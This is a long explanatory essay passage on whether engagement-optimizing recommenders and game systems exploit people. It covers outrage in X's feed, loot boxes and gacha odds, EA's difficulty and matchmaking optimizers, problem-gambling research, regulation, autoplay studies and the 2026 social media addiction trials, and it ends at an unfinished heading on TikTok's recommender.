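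Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views, as in a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues think turning the ranking off had a different effect from turning it on partly because people follow new accounts that the ranking shows them. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would remain in their feeds if they later turned the ranking off. But the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

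It is unclear how much outrage contributed to this. The researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by anger. Activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked feed, while the share from news organizations fell from 27% to 11%. Readers could have changed their minds because they saw more conservative arguments, more anger or less news. X may also have favored some of these posts for reasons other than engagement.

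### Whether the outrage holds attention

A skeptic could accept all of these results and still conclude that outrage matters little, because amplifying it might hold people's attention without changing their minds. A tweet may make someone angry briefly, but seven weeks of X's ranked feed did not make people like the other party any less.

Some evidence points the other way. Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings about the other party, at least briefly. Outrage can also give people false beliefs that a question about warmth might miss. In a survey on Twitter, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked users how outraged they had been when they posted, and asked observers to judge the same posts. Observers consistently thought the users were more outraged than the users had reported, which inflated beliefs about hostility between groups.

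The second premise is that these searches found things that hold people's attention against their considered interest. It can be true without anyone changing their mind, but it requires outrage to keep people on the app, and the evidence for that is surprisingly weak. When Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of hostile posts, they found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes, shares or replies. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Facebook likewise saw no change in activity after it stopped counting angry reactions.

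Piccardi's experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With about 360 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only changes in engagement of around 0.2 standard deviations or more, although adjusting for earlier behavior would lower that threshold somewhat. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's entire ranking increased their measure of engagement by only 0.14 standard deviations. If hostile posts account for part of an increase that small, an experiment of this size would probably miss their effect, though a platform's own A/B tests could detect it.

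The extra outrage may instead be mostly a side effect. A ranker that promotes political posts, or posts that people are likely to answer, will promote many hostile ones even if calmer posts would hold attention just as well. A hostile post that spoils someone's mood without holding their attention any longer harms them but does not exploit their attention.

Replies are a more likely place to find one. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and a ranker that counts the reply as interest will show them more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, while the posts they replied to matched less well and, for Democrats, slightly conflicted with their values. Someone in this pattern spends time on posts they dislike because they keep objecting to them, which is the kind of attention the second premise describes.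 However, the researchers analyzed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 7% of such actions were replies. They have not yet tested whether replying to a disliked post causes X to show more like it.

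## Free-to-play games and loot boxes

A social media company mostly chooses among posts that other people write, while the operator of an online game sets how hard each level is, who plays against whom, what everything costs and when rewards appear. The operator can change many of these settings for one player without anyone noticing, and can measure how much the player spends as well as how long they play.

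### Where the money comes from

Free-to-play games cost nothing to start and earn money from advertising and small purchases inside the game. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) describes a puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*, in which players match pieces of the same color to pass levels. The company puts obstacles in players' way and sells ways around them. A player has up to five lives, loses one with each failure, and gets one back every 30 minutes. From level 40, a "gate" after every twentieth level makes players wait five days before they can continue. Players can buy coins with real money and spend them on extra lives, on aids that make a level easier, or on passing a gate immediately, which costs about $1.

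Most players never buy anything. Only 48% of new users played on the day after installing the game, and 9% played on the 28th day. Of those who kept playing beyond 28 days, 4.1% had spent money by then.

Spending is also very uneven, though only some games depend on a few heavy spenders. *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (2023) analyzed $4.7 billion of purchases by about 69 million mobile game players. According to Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization*, about 1% of players provided about 40% of the revenue in the most unequal games, and the top 1% spent an average of $1,700 each. In the most equal games, the top 1% spent an average of $19 each.

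In a game where 1% of players provide 40% of the revenue, each of them spends about 66 times as much as the average player in the other 99%. If the company tests a new offer and judges it by revenue, the offer can succeed because a few people spend far more, even if most players like it slightly less. Like viewing time, revenue does not distinguish a wealthy player who is happy to spend $1,700 from someone who can't afford it.

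### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

A variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after a number of actions that varies unpredictably around an average. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner studied such schedules in animals in the mid-twentieth century. A pigeon that gets food after every 50th peck tends to pause after eating, because the next meal is always 50 pecks away. If the number varies around 50, any peck might bring food, and the pigeon pecks quickly with little pause. It also keeps pecking for longer after the food stops, because it is used to long runs without any.

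Slot machines and loot boxes both give rewards on this kind of schedule. A loot box is a purchase whose contents the game picks at random. Leon Xiao, a researcher on game monetization, says in ReadWrite's *Loot box regulation faces growing global scrutiny* that a loot box counts as paid if the player spends real money on it, directly or indirectly, and gets a random reward. Games that rely heavily on loot boxes are often called gacha games, after Japanese capsule-toy machines. Loot boxes and similar features earned game companies $23 billion in 2025, according to S&P figures in The Straits Times' *Video games in Europe face new restrictions on age, ‘loot boxes’*.

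### What a 1% item costs

Suppose a player wants one particular item, and each $2 box has a 1% chance of containing it. The player needs an average of 1/0.01, or 100, boxes to get it, at an average cost of $200. The chance of still lacking the item after *n* boxes is 0.99^*n*.

| Boxes opened | Money spent | Chance of still lacking the item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 | 90% |
| 69 | $138 | 50% |
| 100 | $200 | 37% |
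| 230 | $460 | 10% |
| 459 | $918 | 1% |

If everyone keeps buying until they get the item, half of them pay $138 or less. The unluckiest tenth pay an average of about $660 and provide a third of the revenue. The unluckiest 1% provide only about 5.5% of it, so bad luck on this scale cannot explain games in which 1% of players provide 40%. The heaviest spenders presumably also want more items, or keep buying when other people would stop.

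A failed draw doesn't improve the odds of the next one. Someone who has spent $200 without success will still spend another $200 on average. Some games change this by guaranteeing the item after a set number of failures. *Gacha Game* (2022) describes a game that made $3 billion in its first year and charged $2 for a 0.6% chance at a valuable weapon. At those odds alone, the weapon would cost $333 on average, but the rest of the game's design lowered the average to $125, equivalent to a constant 1.6% chance.

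*Gacha Game* explains such designs as a profitable way to sell to buyers who give small probabilities too much weight. For instance, if an item is worth $120 to a player, a 1% chance of getting it is worth $1.20, and a $2 box is a bad purchase. If the player treats the 1% chance as 3%, the box seems worth $3.60. The same offer looks equally good after each failure, so the player may go on to spend more than $120, which they would have refused to pay for the item at the start. This is a mistake by the player's own valuation, which would make the loot box an exploit of judgment as well as attention.

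The paper works out the most profitable sequences of prices and odds for buyers with this bias, one for people who foresee how they will behave after a failure and one for people who don't. It finds that games already use designs that match both. However, the argument is theoretical, and other motives could produce the same designs. For example, developers may offer a guarantee simply to reassure players who have heard about somebody's terrible luck.

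### Choosing how hard the game is

Electronic Arts (EA), a large American game publisher, has used an optimizer to set the difficulty of a game. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the optimizer works in a match-three puzzle game with more than 200 levels.

The system describes a player's position by the current level and the number of attempts at it so far. From any position, the player can win and go to the next level, lose and try again, or quit. EA's records show how often people quit after a win or a loss in each position, where quitting means not playing for seven days. The number of rounds that a player can be expected to play from then on is

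*R* = 1 + *w* × [1 − *c*(win)] × *R*(next level) + (1 − *w*) × [1 − *c*(loss)] × *R*(retry),

where *w* is the chance of winning this round, *c* is the chance of quitting after each result, and the two *R* terms on the right are the rounds still to come for a player who stays. The system begins with the end of the game, where no rounds remain, and works backward, choosing the *w* that makes *R* largest in each position.

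Since *R* changes linearly with *w*, the best choice is normally either the easiest or the hardest round the game allows. In the invented example below, 2% of players quit after a win. Those who stay play 50 more rounds after a win and 52 after a loss, because a player who lost still has the level to pass.

| | Chance of quitting after a loss | Expected rounds after a win | Expected rounds after a loss | Best setting |
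|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 3% | 0.98 × 50 = 49.0 | 0.97 × 52 = 50.4 | Hardest |
| Tenth attempt | 10% | 0.98 × 50 = 49.0 | 0.90 × 52 = 46.8 | Easiest |

The optimizer makes a player lose early, because a loss adds rounds, then helps the player win once another loss would make them likely to leave. Xue and colleagues chose to maximize rounds played partly to keep the system from making the game so easy that people rushed through it.

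The system changes the difficulty by picking the starting arrangement of the pieces. Each level has 100 arrangements, and on one level players won 15% of attempts with the hardest and 75% with the easiest. Before each round, the game gets a suitable arrangement from EA's server. According to Xue and colleagues, the change has to be invisible because players who noticed it would feel less accomplishment when they won.

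EA compared these boards with random ones in live A/B tests on iPhones and Android phones. In about the first month, players with the optimized boards played about 4.5% more rounds. In the second phase, after the system had gathered more data, they played 7% to 8% more rounds, and total playing time rose by 8% to 9%. Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement to better estimates of how boards and players behave. The result is a small example of a stronger search producing more engagement, although the players and the game's age also changed between phases. Spending did not change significantly, perhaps because the players the system kept from quitting were unlikely to pay.

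Whether the extra rounds came from an exploit depends on what players would think of the method. Many would welcome an easier board after ten failures, but fewer would accept a harder board selected because losing would keep them playing. The published results don't separate the extra rounds due to easier boards from those due to harder ones.

### An easier game that earned more

The company in the study by Ascarza and colleagues set difficulty with a simple rule instead of an optimizer. It gave easier boards to players who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, and the less they had played, the easier the boards became. The company tested the rule on about 330,000 players, with a randomly chosen group who kept the normal boards.

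On the first day, players with easier boards won 51% of their rounds, compared with 37% in the other group. Over the next month they played about ten more rounds each, an increase in engagement of roughly 20%. They also spent more money, which surprised the company, because its designers had assumed that people pay when a game is hard. In any given round, players with easier boards were less likely to use the aids that coins can buy, but they came back more often. When a gate stopped them, they were also nearly a fifth more likely to pay real money to pass it, though from a very low base. People who have made a lot of progress in a day seem more reluctant to stop.

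The test therefore found a way to raise revenue that contradicted the designers' own theory. The result is weaker evidence of an exploit, because players won more often and some of them paid a dollar to continue the game. A critic would object to the five-day wait, which people designed rather than discovered through testing.

King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga*, also uses players' behavior to decide which levels to keep. According to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*, the company combines how long players take to pass a level with how long they take to abandon it. It does this to separate hard levels from levels that are no fun, since people quit both.

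### Choosing the opponent

In games between two people, the operator can also choose the opponent. Most systems pair players of similar skill on the assumption that a fair match is the most enjoyable. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed choosing the pairs that make people least likely to stop playing. Several of the researchers worked at EA, and their data came from one of its games. The share of players who stopped for a week depended on their last three results:

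| Last three results | Stopped playing for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose someone who has lost twice in a row plays someone who has won twice in a row. Their combined risk of stopping is 7.6% (2.7% + 4.9%) if the first player wins and 8.8% (5.1% + 3.7%) if the second wins. A system designed to keep both people playing would therefore do better to match the losing player with an opponent they can beat.

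Chen and colleagues' method does this for everyone waiting for a match. It uses skill ratings to predict who would win each possible match, and a second model to predict how likely each player is to stop playing after each result. Each possible pair's score is the sum of the two players' risks, and a standard algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total. Fair matches are the best choice only under particular conditions. For example, if a player's risk of leaving depended only on the latest result, fair matches would be best when two draws cause fewer players to leave than a win and a loss.

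The test was a simulation, with no live players. Its models used data from 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people. With 500 players waiting, the method kept an average of 261.2 playing within the next eight hours, compared with 259.2 under skill matching. Even a version designed to drive away as many people as possible kept 258.2, so the choice of opponent made little difference in a single match. With 100 players waiting, the method did slightly worse than skill matching.

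The average advantage over skill matching was 0.7%. Chen and colleagues calculate that this would grow to 15% over 20 matches, since 1.007²⁰ is about 1.15, but they did not simulate 20 matches in a row. The simulation used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so the method would have looked successful even if the model was wrong about real players. Chen and colleagues add that the same framework could be used to increase spending instead of playing time.

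### A patent for selling through matchmaking

Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, patented a matchmaking system designed to increase spending. In the first claim of *System and Method for Driving Microtransactions in Multiplayer Video Games*, the system identifies an item relevant to a player who doesn't own it, finds a second player who does, and puts the two in the same match to encourage a purchase. For example, it could pair a novice with an expert whose weapon the novice might then want, as Wawro (2017) explains in *Activision patents matchmaking tech that can push players to buy upgrades*.

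The patent is not evidence that anyone built the system it describes, let alone that the system works, but it is often cited as if it described what games do. Activision filed it in 2015 and received it in October 2017. A spokesperson then called it exploratory work by a research team independent of the game studios, as Twinfinite reported, and said no game used it. Bungie, the studio behind *Destiny*, said its game had none of these functions, according to GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions*. The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, and their statements don't cover later years.

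EA's difficulty system is better documented. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* describes a patent the company received in 2019 on adjusting difficulty by choosing a starting board. EA's researchers had already published results from live games.

### Learned prices and personal offers

Recent experiments show that algorithms can also learn which offer to make to each customer. The published results closest to free-to-play games come from similar businesses. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a fantasy-sports company that used a bandit to personalize part of its list of contests for more than 6 million users. The bandit learned from uplift, the change in behavior that an offer causes. A customer who would spend $20 with or without an offer has an uplift of zero, so showing them the offer gains the company nothing. An A/B test found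 a significant improvement in the company's combined measure of success.

In *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025) worked with an online retailer that sends a daily discount of 10% to 20% to each of more than 20 million customers. Their algorithm for deciding who gets which discount raised revenue by 4.5% in an A/B test. They also modeled customers who remember the best discount of the past several days and are more likely to buy if that discount was poor. In that model, the most profitable plan is a run of poor discounts followed by a good one. This resembles a schedule of occasional rewards, but it works by lowering the discount customers expect.

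Another system sets the rewards people get for watching advertisements. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a version that learns directly from past records with one that also builds a model of how users respond. In a live test with more than 10 million devices in each group, the version without the user model had 24% more exposures but earned 4.8% less revenue at about the same cost. A search for revenue therefore does not always lead to more engagement.

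### Loot boxes and problem gambling

The best-studied harm connected with game monetization is problem gambling, in which people keep gambling despite serious damage to their lives. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. Loot box spending accounted statistically for about 5% of the differences in severity (η² = 0.054), compared with about 0.4% for other in-game purchases (η² = 0.004). This suggests that the link has to do with the random reward rather than spending in general.

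People who volunteer for a survey about loot boxes may be unusual, and they may guess what the researchers expect. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed another 1,172 gamers without telling them the purpose, and found almost the same effect (0.051). *Adolescents and loot boxes* found a larger effect among older teenagers (0.120), and those who had bought loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high for problem gambling as those who had not. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022), in *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, also found the link to problem gambling among 2,728 players, but found no association between loot box spending and well-being.

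None of these surveys can establish which causes which. Loot boxes may lead players into gambling, or people who already have a gambling problem may be drawn to loot boxes. *Beyond loot boxes* adds that some third factor may cause both.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared players' spending before and after the game *Heroes of the Storm* dropped loot boxes, and found that problem gamblers spent significantly less afterward. If they simply overspent on everything in games, the removal should have made little difference to them. The result is fragile, because it was no longer significant in some analyses after a correction for testing several hypotheses. It also fits both main explanations, that loot boxes cause gambling problems and that they attract people who already have them, since spending would fall either way.

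Whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them matters less for the question of exploits than for public health. Even if loot boxes mainly attract people who already struggle to control their gambling, they still take money that these people would, on reflection, rather not spend. A company that tests its offers by revenue could come to rely on these customers without trying to find them.

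### Regulation

Most rules on loot boxes concern children. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. According to WH Partners' *The Proposed Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would restrict loot boxes and pay-to-win features for under-18s and require games to show what virtual items cost in real money. The proposal is not yet law and may change. A draft leaked before the proposal would have banned paid loot boxes for minors and allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for some violations, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Leaked EU proposal targets loot boxes and addictive game design*.

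In June 2026, PEGI, the European age-rating system, began rating games with paid random items as suitable only for ages 16 and over. Games with countdown offers or penalties for missing a day now need a rating of at least 12, according to Mondaq's *PEGI Updates EU Video Game Age-Rating System* (2026). Raters can check for features like these, but they would struggle to spot a system that secretly gives one player harder boards than another.

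A Brazilian law against selling loot boxes to minors was due to take effect in March 2026. Belgium treats paid loot boxes as illegal gambling but does not enforce its ban, according to Rambler's *Правительства против лутбоксов*. The United States largely leaves the industry to regulate itself, but in January 2025 the distributor of the game *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission case and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent.

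Britain reviewed its gambling law and left it unchanged, and the industry published its own principles in 2023. The advertising regulator said that from May 26, 2026 it would monitor whether app store listings disclose loot boxes, according to Mondaq's *New Tough Measures Brought In By The ASA On Advertising Loot Boxes*. Voluntary rules had achieved little by then. The Straits Times cites a 2025 paper by Xiao, who found that none of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain asked for a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to minors.

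## Discovered by machines, designed by people or inherited

The third premise is that searches found some of these exploits before anyone knew of them or intended them. A ranker that fills a feed with quarrels may have found something new about people, or only something newspaper editors already knew. Judging the premise requires tracing where particular exploits came from.

### Four origins

An inherited exploit is one that older media already used. A designed exploit starts with a person's theory of why it will work. A selected exploit starts as one of several human proposals and wins a test, even if nobody can explain why. A learned exploit is a pattern that a model picks up from behavior without anyone proposing or naming it.

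| Origin | Did people know of it before? | Did someone intend its effect? | Would people have found it without the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Yes | Usually | They already had |
| Designed | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Selected by test | Sometimes | They wanted a winner, but may not know why it won | Sometimes |
| Learned by a model | No | No | Probably not |

The last question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun history without the search. The best available evidence comes from checking whether experts could have predicted the result. At Upworthy, professional advice often failed to predict whether a wording cue would raise or lower clicks, so editors who relied on that advice would have missed some of what the tests found.

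The answers also depend on how specifically one describes an exploit. People have always known that insults provoke replies, but perhaps only a model has detected that one particular man answers posts about parking disputes late at night. Almost every exploit is inherited when described broadly, but a narrow enough description makes almost any recommendation a discovery. The premise matters most if a search has found a new kind of exploit that someone familiar with all the old tricks would not recognize.

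### Newspapers and slot machines

Publishers and writers used sensation and withheld information to attract readers long before A/B testing. In August 1835 the New York *Sun*, a penny paper, ran a series of articles claiming that an astronomer had seen winged people on the moon. In the 1890s Joseph Pulitzer's *World* and William Randolph Hearst's *Journal* competed for New York's readers with huge headlines about crime, scandal and war. Writers of serial fiction ended installments at moments of suspense so that readers would buy the next one. Upworthy's tests mainly helped its editors apply these old methods more precisely, by finding which headline worked best for each story.

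Slot machines have a more mixed history. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes in *Addiction by Design* (2012) how the industry spent decades adjusting its machines to keep people playing. Many of the gamblers she interviewed in Las Vegas had come to play less to win than to stay in what they called the "machine zone", a trance in which they lost awareness of everything else.

Some of the slot machine industry's methods came from a designer's reasoning. In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a way for a computer chip to choose where each reel stops. If a reel has 22 positions and one shows the jackpot symbol, a player would reasonably guess that the symbol lands on the payline one time in 22. But the chip can draw a number from 1 to 64 and assign only one of those numbers to the jackpot, so the symbol lands there one time in 64. With three such reels, the chance of a jackpot falls from 1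 in 10,648 to 1 in 262,144, which lets the casino offer a much bigger prize.

The chip can also assign extra numbers to the blank spaces on either side of the jackpot symbol. If each of those spaces gets five numbers and the symbol gets one, the symbol stops just above or below the line ten times as often as on it, compared with twice as often on an ordinary reel. Players see many more near misses, although these don't help them predict the next spin. A person could work out this design on paper, so no search was needed to find it.

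Other features came from watching gamblers. Casinos gave players loyalty cards to insert in the machines, which recorded how much they bet and how long they stayed. Manufacturers and casinos could then see which games kept people playing and make more games like those. This was an early form of selection by test, although it lacked random assignment and was much slower than a test on a website.

### Infinite scroll and autoplay

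In 2006, the interface designer Aza Raskin created infinite scroll, which loads more items whenever someone nears the bottom of a page. He understood that page breaks interrupt people, and he wanted to spare them the annoyance of clicking through to another page. He did not intend the hours that people would go on to spend with the feature, and he later said that he regretted creating it.

Companies that adopted infinite scroll later had more chance to see its effect. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* quotes Arturo Béjar, who worked at Facebook and later advised Instagram. He recalls that Instagram once showed users a message saying "you're all caught up", then added suggested posts below it so people could keep scrolling. Instagram's staff presumably expected some people to continue, but Béjar's account doesn't establish whether they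 thought users would welcome the extra posts.

Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, resembles broadcast television, which always ran one program into the next. Netflix made the effect stronger by starting the next episode of the same series after five seconds. Netflix leaves autoplay on by default, but viewers have been able to turn it off since 2020.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how turning off autoplay affects viewing. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. They randomly assigned 38 of them to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, while the other 38 left it on. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them, so the researchers could compare each group's viewing during the study with its viewing over the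 previous six months.

| | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | −21 minutes |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | −17.6 minutes |
| Gap between videos within a session | About 1 minute | +24 seconds |
| Gap between sessions | About 18 hours | No clear change |

Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because taking part in the study made people think about Netflix, but it rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. These participants took a little longer between episodes and stopped sooner, but came back to Netflix about as often. Autoplay makes a session more "moreish", in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, because it lets people continue without deciding to.

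The size of the effect is uncertain. The sample was small, and the researchers judged chance variation by comparing the study period with 164 earlier periods that overlapped heavily. Six months contain only about 16 separate periods of that length, so the result is less secure than 164 comparisons would suggest. Netflix's records also don't show whether someone was watching or asleep. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the lost viewing may be video that would have played while they slept.

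Participants disagreed about whether they wanted autoplay. Before the study, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% were reluctant to let videos continue automatically, though all of them had autoplay on. Of the 38 who tried Netflix without it, about half planned to turn it back on, often because they didn't want to reach for the remote. About a third planned to leave it off, including one who had noticed for the first time how many episodes he was watching. If a feature is addictive when people choosing in advance would rather not have it, autoplay was addictive for roughly a dozen people in this study.

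A company that tested autoplay by viewing time would almost certainly have kept it. In that case, autoplay would have been both designed by people and selected by testing. The researchers knew of no earlier published measurement of autoplay's effect on subscription video services, so it is unclear how much such tests influenced Netflix's decision.

### Intent in court

Lawsuits over features like these have made some companies' internal documents public. The first to reach a jury concerned a woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had started using YouTube at age six and Instagram at nine and had become addicted. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. According to DT Next, it awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

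KGM's lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately made their products addictive to children and had borrowed heavily from slot machines and the cigarette industry. If they are right, the main exploits in her case were inherited or designed. That would be bad for the companies, but it would give little support to the third premise.

Meta and YouTube set targets for how much people used their products. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12% the following year. A slide deck on Meta's plans for 2017 listed time spent as a "top line goal" and "under 13s" as a "big bet", according to MLex. YouTube aimed for more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. A company can pursue such targets by offering better videos or by making it harder to leave,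 so the targets alone don't establish that anyone intended an exploit.

DT Next reports that an Instagram employee described the company's staff as "basically pushers" and that a YouTube memo reportedly listed "viewer addiction" as a goal. If the memo meant this literally, it is direct evidence of intent. The remark about pushers is more ambiguous, because an employee can recognize what a product does to people without having planned it. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that Meta insiders saw its algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". This fits selected and learned exploits better than designed ones, since a system tuned this way would keep whatever raised engagement, including things no one had thought of.

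The companies rejected this account. Zuckerberg testified that Meta no longer has goals for time spent and that people use Instagram more because it is valuable. Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube engineer who has written about its move to watch time, said the company wanted to give people value rather than hook them on binge-viewing, according to Oman Observer's *Landmark social media addiction trial assumes* (2026). Meta's lawyers blamed KGM's difficult home life for her problems. They said in opening statements that three of her therapists and doctors, who believe social media addiction can exist, had never diagnosed her with it (Fortune, 2026). YouTube's lawyer said her medical records contained no mention of an addiction to YouTube. These arguments mostly concern whether the apps harmed KGM, not how the companies arrived at their designs.

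The verdict doesn't settle intent either. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care and doesn't require intent to harm. Punitive damages in California require more, but conscious disregard for people's safety can be enough.

On June 9, 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies' requests for a new trial. The companies had relied partly on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports her view that the law does not address design choices and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that YouTube's design maximized engagement "to the point of creating addiction". A judge ruling on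 such a motion decides whether the evidence could support the verdict, not whether she would have reached it herself. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too, according to Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

Section 230 also affects which exploits a trial can reveal. To get around it, KGM's lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The exploits a ranker learns would mostly be choices about which posts to show to whom, which is close to the material the jurors had to ignore. The prominence of designed features in court is therefore poor evidence that they matter most.

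A larger case, brought by state governments against Meta, went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. A coalition of 29 state attorneys general accused the company of intentionally designing addictive systems (Hutchinson, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, 2026). Béjar testified that autoplay, "like" counters and infinite scroll were "inherently unsafe for teenagers" (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). He also said that Instagram's optional safety settings were "designed to fail" because most people would never turn them on.

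The trial ended without a verdict, and on August 26 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and to add safety measures for children, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A November report, *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), puts Meta's deals with nearly every state and territory at up to $18 billion. Of that, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

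A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, also ended early. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2, two days before opening statements. KGM's was then still the only individual lawsuit a jury had decided. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view, so these settlements may have left some evidence about intent undisclosed.

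### Candidates for learned exploits

Nobody plans an exploit that a system learns, so evidence of one has to come from the system's behavior rather than from emails about what people planned. Four findings about feeds, games and headlines are among the better candidates for such evidence.

| Finding | Did people know of it before? | Did someone intend it? | Would people have found it without the search? |
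|---|---|---|---|
| X's reply predictor promoted ragebait | Yes | Not according to X's former head of product | Yes |
| EA's optimizer gave players hard boards early and easy boards later | In broad terms | EA wanted more play but did not specify this pattern | Partly |
| Easier boards in another puzzle game raised spending | The designers expected the opposite | No, as far as spending is concerned | Perhaps, with a different theory |
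| "She" raised clicks on Upworthy's headlines, and "we" lowered them | Probably not | No | Unlikely |

X's ranker learned from data which posts would provoke which people. But people already knew that starting an argument gets attention, so the ranker rediscovered a familiar exploit.

EA's optimizer is a better candidate for discovery by machine. People already knew that a narrow failure makes players try again, but the exact point at which another loss would drive a player away was new, and it differed from level to level. The case is also unusually easy to understand, because a person can read the optimizer's settings and see why it selects a loss.

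Two of the findings are examples of selection by test, because people proposed the easier boards in the other puzzle game and wrote all of Upworthy's headlines. Researchers noticed the effects of pronouns only years later, when they pooled thousands of tests. An editor who kept publishing the winning headlines would have favored "she" over "we" without knowing it. This is good evidence that a search can accumulate patterns nobody has identified. However, the effects were small, and few readers would feel exploited by the choice of pronoun.

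None of the four clearly meets all three conditions: a model learned it, nobody knew of it beforehand, and people would reject it on reflection. The premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about what people intended than about what they knew. Ragebait on X was apparently unintended, as was the misinformation that spread because Facebook gave angry reactions extra weight. But experienced editors could have predicted both, and a regulator could have put both on a list of known risks. There is little documented evidence of exploits that nobody could have listed.

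### Why they are hard to find

One reason for the thin evidence is that a trained model does not contain a list of what it has learned. Many recommenders describe each person and each post with a row of numbers, often hundreds of them, which training adjusts until the predictions fit people's behavior. In a simple version, the model multiplies each of the person's numbers by the matching number for the post and adds up the results. With only two numbers each, a person at (3, 4) and a post at (2, 1) get a score of

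3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10.

Now turn both sets of numbers by 90 degrees, as if rotating a map. The person moves to (−4, 3) and the post to (−1, 2), and the score is

(−4) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 10.

Rotating the vectors for all people and posts in the same way can change every number in them without changing any of the model's scores. A single number therefore need not represent any one trait, such as a weakness for unresolved quarrels. That weakness could be spread across all the numbers, and a second model could make identical predictions with completely different numbers. Larger ranking models are even harder to interpret because they add many more steps between these numbers and the final score.

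Logs record what people did with the posts they saw, but many features of those posts occur together, so it is hard to tell which one people responded to. Suppose viewers linger on videos of home repairs that go wrong. They may enjoy the suspense, want to avoid the same mistake, or like the presenter. An A/B test doesn't separate these explanations either, because companies usually compare whole versions of a model. If a new version changes the ranking of millions of posts and raises time spent by 0.3%, the company can justify launching it without knowing which of those changes helped.

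Researchers looking for an exploit that a recommender has learned would first have to guess what it is. They could then label posts that contain it, show some people more of these posts and others fewer, and ask whether people would rather have avoided them. Piccardi and colleagues labelled hostile political posts and varied how many of them people saw, but hostility was an obvious candidate. Once researchers have described a pattern well enough to test it, someone can often point to an older example. If repair videos hold people through suspense, for example, they use the same method as serial fiction. This kind of research is therefore more likely to confirm familiar exploits than to find strange ones, so the shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that learned exploits are rare.

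A company could search more broadly by predicting its ranker's scores from features that people already understand, such as a post's topic, length and anger, and then studying the posts that score far higher than predicted. Outside researchers would struggle to do this, since they rarely have both the model and the logs. The company would still have to ask viewers about these posts, because many would score highly for a harmless reason, such as a running joke that only a few thousand people understand.

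## TikTok's recommender

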